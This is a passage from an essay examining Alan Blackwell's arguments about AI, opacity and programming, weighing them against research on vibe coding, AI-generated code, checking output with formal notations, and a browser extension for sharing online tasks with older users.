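The people out of sight include the workers who label training data. Blackwell wrote in a 2017 paper that companies recruit thousands of them through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, pay them pennies and keep their identities secret. In 2024 he extended the charge to language models. Companies built them from data collected about users and from public resources such as Wikipedia and academic papers, and now promote the models as if they were the authors. Copy-editing agencies trained models on the work of freelance editors and are replacing those editors with the models. By 2025 he was describing machine learning's business models as "extractive" because they concentrate wealth and authority with whoever owns the data infrastructure. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology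 lists a blog post of his from that April titled "AI is a Business Model, not a Technology".

Users also lose power when a system is opaque. An employee can check a payroll formula, but someone refused a loan by a trained system has to ask the company for a reason and hope that it is the real one. Blackwell warns in his 2025 paper that language models make this loss of power harder to notice, because they work by imitation but their output looks like an explicit description of what the computer will do. He fears that treating prompts as program instructions could give more power to totalitarians "behind a façade of statistical consensus". The user writes the prompt, but the company that trained the model has shaped how it responds.

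A system's training data can carry its makers' assumptions. Blackwell met a researcher who was training a system to classify people in photographs as male or female. Crowd workers had labelled the photographs, so the system's high "accuracy" meant that it usually agreed with the crowd workers, but the researcher thought it might become an independent and objective guide to gender. When Blackwell worried about how it would classify transgender people, the researcher saw no problem, because it would report their "real" gender. Blackwell thinks the term "objective function" encourages such mistakes. "Objective" here means a goal, like the destination entered into a satnav, but people can easily take it to mean impartial.

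Blackwell gives a more dangerous example from policing. If police arrest dark-skinned people more often, and a system learns from arrest records what a criminal looks like, it will recommend arresting dark-skinned people. The new arrests will then seem to confirm that the system was right.

The book has a chapter on "WEIRD" code. Psychologists use this acronym for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are a minority of humanity but supply most of the subjects for psychology experiments. Language is one example of this bias. Blackwell writes academic papers in his first language, while many scientists elsewhere pay copy editors before journals will take their English seriously. He compares this expense to a tax.

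A tool's origin does not settle its worth. In Blackwell's own history of the field, Cold War spending at American universities drove advanced computing research, and programming languages, including Smalltalk, came from the same research environment as AI. Most programming languages take their keywords from English. Excel translates its function names, so a German clerk types `WENN` instead of `IF`, but Microsoft decides which languages to include.

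Blackwell concedes much of this. In his 2025 paper, he says that standardised systems of description can cause "epistemic injustice", wronging people by discounting what they know, and can spread a fragile global monoculture. He sees the same impulse to standardise in projects to create a universal language for describing knowledge, such as the Wikimedia Foundation's Wikilambda. He proposes making description less centralised. His attempts to reduce the harm include notations that ordinary users can work with and research on Indigenous approaches to AI.

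He could add that a narrow assumption does less damage when the people it affects can change it. A clinic's spreadsheet may allow only two entries under "gender", but a receptionist can add a third in a minute. The researcher's photograph classifier would need new labels and more training to recognise a third category, and even then a photograph would not be a reliable guide to someone's gender.

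This reply works only where users can access the list. A government database with two permitted entries is ordinary hand-written code, but a citizen cannot edit it, just as they cannot retrain a classifier. Companies can also keep hand-written rules secret. Premise 4 is therefore a good argument against systems that affected people cannot inspect or change, whether programmers wrote the rules or training produced them. It favours notations only when people can access them and have the skill to use them. Newfield drew a similar conclusion in the review that Downes quotes, writing that "we must organize widespread social means to learn everyday programming".

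## Whether language models that write code weaken the case

Teaching everyday programming to large numbers of people would take years, and many can already get code more quickly by telling a language model what a program should do. Blackwell anticipated this. Penguin Random House lists the second chapter of *Moral Codes* as "Would You Like Me to Do the Rest? When AI Makes Code" and the third as "Why Is Code Not like AI?" He made specific predictions about generated code in his 2022 essay, when tools such as GitHub's Copilot mostly offered to complete code that a programmer had begun.

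### What Blackwell expected

Blackwell compared a model that turns an English request into code to a "stochastic compiler". An ordinary compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, and in a stochastic one, chance plays a part in the translation. Blackwell expected programmers to keep chance to a minimum, since few would want random variations on code that ought to work. But with little randomness, he argued, the output would be close to plagiarism of the code in the training data. The prompt would then be a search query for code that had worked before rather than a specification for a new program.

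Blackwell predicted a bright future for machine learning in programming, mainly as a better version of the predictive text in programmers' editors. He thought GitHub's phrase "AI pair programmer" was implausible. He also expected that few programmers would want to accept generated code without understanding what it did.

Blackwell also questions the broader idea of artificial general intelligence, which he describes as the belief that today's learning algorithms, given enough computing power, will come to think subjectively as humans do, with emotions and consciousness. He finds this belief hard to justify on technical grounds, and repeats a comparison of it to the claim that an aeroplane will lay an egg if it flies fast enough.

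### What the record overturns

The search-query claim is wrong as a general description. Suppose the payroll clerk asks for a formula that adds 62% of the hourly rate for every hour above 37. Nobody may well have written that formula before, but a model can produce it with the randomness turned off, because the prompt is an informal specification that supplies the new numbers.

Today's language models can also work as agents, which means they can operate other software. An agent can write a program, run it, use the error message to revise the code and try again. Blackwell's information-theory argument includes two sources of information, the training data and a random number generator, and the error message is a third. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

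New mathematics is even harder to explain as retrieval. AI systems have now solved problems that mathematicians had not solved, so they could not have looked up the answers.

A milder version of the plagiarism charge may apply to style. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Gao and colleagues suggest that amateurs who generate websites may end up with similar-looking designs, because models often reproduce the dominant conventions in their training data.

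Blackwell's prediction about programmers' caution has also fared badly. In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for making software by telling a model what you want. He described accepting every change without reading it, in a post quoted in *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has a collection of 244 vibe-coded tools. To make them easier to browse, he had a model analyse their code and sort them by the software libraries they use.

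The aeroplane comparison has also failed as a forecast of what computers can do. Within a few years, more computing power and better training have taken models from finishing sentences to proving theorems. But Blackwell's wording is about subjective experience, and a correct proof is no evidence either way about whether the system that produced it feels anything.

### Checking the output

Someone still has to check whether a generated result is right, and formal notations are very useful for this. In Lean, for example, people or machines write out every step of a proof so that a program can test whether each follows from the ones before. If an AI system's proof passes this test, a mathematician can trust the checker instead of the system, but must still read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure that it is the one they wanted and not an easier claim that resembles it. This supports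 Blackwell's preference for artificial languages with exact meanings, but it gives little support to his hope that everyone could use them, because few people outside mathematics and computer science can read Lean.

The statement needs reading because a program can do exactly what someone asked and still be wrong. The computer scientist Clayton Lewis describes such a case in PPIG's *Proceedings of the 36th Annual Workshop* (2025), from a meeting of the Psychology of Programming Interest Group. Lewis asked an AI tool for a simulation in which each individual imitates the neighbour whose past actions most resemble its own. The results looked odd, and Lewis spent a lot of time hunting for the tool's mistake before finding it in the request. Lewis had specified cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers. For the histories 1, 1, 1 and 9, 9, 9 it gives:

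(1×9 + 1×9 + 1×9) / (√3 × √243) = 27/27 = 1

A score of 1 is the highest possible, so the simulation treated two very different individuals as a perfect match. When Lewis later asked for the simulation without naming a measure, the model Claude used a better one. The less precise request gave a better program, which counts against the idea that precision always gives users more control.

Code has the advantage that it can do the same thing every time. Agents are less consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested them on repeated runs of the same tasks, and of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once in five runs, only 12 succeeded every time. The average score hid this because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.

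Such inconsistency does less harm when a model writes a program than when it does the job itself. Suppose a model works out the payroll correctly in 97% of months, and a mistake in one month does not affect the next. It then has a 0.97¹², or about 69%, chance of getting through a year without mistakes. If the model instead writes the overtime formula once and the clerk checks it, the formula will treat the same hours the same way every month.

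### Prompting as the better language

Some people think code is an unnecessary step. In the Future of Coding online community, j posted Blackwell's call for better programming languages and less AI. Another member, t, replied that prompting is, or could become, a better way to instruct computers. They pointed out that employers don't train new staff by writing down what to do in every conceivable situation. But employers do write contracts and pay scales, because the people affected need to know the rules in advance.

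In *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, Sarkar (2023) gave eight reasons why people who are not professional programmers might still need code, and considered which would last. The first, that models often failed to produce correct code, is now much weaker. Another was that someone who has learned a programming language is more likely to notice that a task can be automated, though Sarkar thought that models might eventually suggest the automations themselves.

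Trust looked like a more durable reason to keep code visible to users. Spreadsheet users trust the SUM function because it follows a fixed procedure that a company they trust has written and checked. A model's explanation of its own code has no such guarantee. In one of Sarkar's examples, someone asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model wrote code that counted the games New Orleans had hosted. The number might look plausible, but anyone who reads "Host City" in the code can spot the mistake.

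Sarkar also considered whether the informality of prompting is an illusion. People who need exact results may develop a stricter kind of English for instructing models, much as lawyers have for contracts. They would then have to do some of the learning that prompting was supposed to remove. But Sarkar questioned whether most people need to understand their programs at all. Many who program for themselves are content with code that is partly wrong, and fix the errors by hand. If a model consistently does what they want, they may have no reason to learn how the code works.

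### What happens when people vibe-code

Sarkar and Drosos did what they call the first empirical study of vibe coding. In March and early April 2025 they searched YouTube and Twitch and listed 35 videos. They chose five for close analysis, favouring long, lightly edited sessions in which programmers thought aloud while working on realistic projects. The five videos total 8 hours and 27 minutes and cover four projects, including new features for a gaming website and a tool to help international students apply for jobs.

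The programmers kept paying attention to the code, although Karpathy had recommended forgetting about it. They asked for a change, scanned the result, ran the program, and then either asked again or edited the code by hand. They sometimes scanned very quickly, and one programmer accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. When the job-application tool showed a blank screen, its developer went straight to the browser's error log. Another programmer fixed some overcomplicated code and remarked that the average vibe coder might not be able to. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that vibe coding still requires expertise, but that people use this expertise more to judge code and decide when to take over than to write code.

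They also noticed that early results shaped later ones, an effect they call context momentum. In a video outside the final five, a user building an exchange-rate app asked for historical rates, and the model supplied a box for choosing a single date. The user had wanted a range but accepted this. When the user later explicitly requested a range in another part of the app, the new code still fetched only one date. Sarkar and Drosos compare this to premature commitment, one of Green's cognitive dimensions, though here the commitment comes from the conversation's history and is hard to attribute to a notation.

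Everyone in the five videos could already program and was performing for an audience, and the models they used are long out of date. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a payroll clerk could achieve today, and later research has only partly filled the gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources to discuss audiences and tasks. Of these, 78% were oriented towards novices, but the review reports no finding on how novices and experts differ. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) advises that coding expertise is not strictly necessary, but that agents give the best results to people with software engineering knowledge. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) gives its main result in its title, based on tasks involving programs with graphical interfaces, where users can often see whether the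 result is right. This correlation does not prove that learning to program would make someone better at vibe coding, but it gives no support to the idea that programming knowledge has become useless.

Vibe coding makes software easier to change, at least at first. Church (2025), in *Vibing*, calls it "low viscosity programming with aliens" and expects some of the shifts it has brought to last. A user can turn 40 headings blue with one sentence to a model, whether or not the headings share a style. But *Vibe Coding*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, warns that when people pay little attention to the code, a model can quickly produce a lot of very poor code that is then hard even for a model to change.

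Coding agents may also let more people invent new kinds of software. *Apps and programming*, on Andy Matuschak's website, points out that programmers have dominated the invention of interfaces because programming is the only skill that is enough by itself to produce working software. It gives early reports that agents are changing this, but says the one-off apps agents make are usually toys.

Jin (2025), in *Vibe Coding, Interface Flattening*, is more concerned with who ends up in control. People can shut down a computer by using a menu, typing a command or pressing a button. With an agent, they can type a sentence into the same box they use for everything else. Jin calls this "interface flattening". There is more machinery underneath, however, because the sentence usually goes to a model on a company's servers, and other software converts the model's output into commands. Power therefore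 moves towards the companies that provide the models and set the technical standards. Programmers used to depend on compilers and libraries that changed relatively little and were often open source, whereas a proprietary model's output may be impossible to reproduce.

This adds to Blackwell's warning about opaque systems, but it applies more to writing a program than to running it. Once a model has written a renaming script, the owner can keep it, run it without the company, and ask a rival model to change it. Vibe coding lets far more people instruct and change software. But Blackwell also wants people to understand their software, and an owner who cannot read the script is little closer to that.

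### The 200 files again

The attention investment model helps to show when that understanding is worth having. In the earlier example, renaming 200 files by hand took 1,000 seconds, and trying a handwritten script cost 800 seconds on average. Suppose a model now writes the script. The user spends 30 seconds on the prompt and 240 checking the result, and the script still fails one time in five:

30 + 240 + (0.2 × 1,000) = 470 seconds

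The generated script is by far the best choice, and would be worth trying at any risk below 73%. In 2023, Sarkar asked what would happen to attention investment once automation took almost no effort, and suggested that trust and a sense of agency might then matter more than saving effort.

If the user skips the check, the task takes only 30 seconds, but one time in five the files end up with wrong names and the user doesn't notice. If an unnoticed failure eventually takes up *D* seconds, the expected time is 30 + 0.2*D* seconds. Assuming the check would have caught every failure, skipping it is the worse choice when *D* is above 2,200 seconds, or about 37 minutes. Skipping it may be sensible for holiday photographs, but it would be reckless for a solicitor's evidence files, which other documents refer to by name.

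Checking takes 240 of the 270 seconds the user spends before any failure. If a better way of writing prompts halved the typing, it would save 15 seconds, while a more readable programming language that halved the checking would save 120. Blackwell's call for better languages therefore still makes sense when a model writes the code, but the languages need to be easy to read.

Lewis has proposed a language of this kind. One of his examples is a small program that displays nine coins. In Claude's version, flipping a coin involves a conditional rule, which seems an odd way to represent turning something over. Lewis imagines a system whose objects, like children's wooden blocks, are always visible, stay where they are and can be turned. The AI tool would write a line for the user to read, such as "flip all the coins in row 1", along with the conventional code behind it. The tool would be responsible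 for making the two agree. Lewis calls this a fantasy system and does not know how much real programming it could handle.

### Sharing an online task

Blackwell's 2022 essay recommended "mixed-initiative" programming assistants, in which either the person or the software can start an action. The software weighs the benefit of stepping in against the disruption of an unwanted interruption. Claxton and Blackwell applied the idea to a browser extension that divides a task between people and software. It is meant for people who struggle with online services, particularly older people with mild cognitive impairment.

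A volunteer first uses a simple visual language to describe how to do a task, such as applying for a Blue Badge, a British parking permit for disabled people. The volunteer adds steps such as "click" or "write" and selects the part of the web page each one refers to. The extension turns these steps into written instructions. At a second level of help, it also scrolls to the right button and outlines it in pink. At a third, it carries out the steps itself until the person being helped has to make a decision.

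The extension uses the pauses between mouse movements and scrolling to estimate whether someone is struggling, and may then offer more help. The offer disappears after a few seconds if the person ignores it. If the instructions seem to be at fault, the extension adds a note for the volunteer, who can correct them.

Claxton and Blackwell tested the two roles separately, with six people in each. The volunteers were Cambridge students, confident online but not expert programmers. Each made five sets of instructions in less than half an hour in total, and all 30 sets worked. Every student confused "select" with "click" at least once, but they learned the difference by trying the steps out. The people receiving help came from a walking group and a Women's Institute. Most found the help useful, especially the pink outlines, but half of them largely ignored the written instructions. One person complained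 that the page had "gone ballistic" when it scrolled automatically before they had finished reading.

The study is good evidence that Cambridge students with little programming experience can use this notation. It is much weaker evidence that the help works, because Claxton and Blackwell chose fairly easy tasks to avoid upsetting anyone, and some participants could complete them without support. They also did not compare the extension with an AI agent that fills in the form by itself. An agent might save everyone time, but Claxton and Blackwell wanted people to become more capable, and they note that this does not happen when a helper takes over the device.
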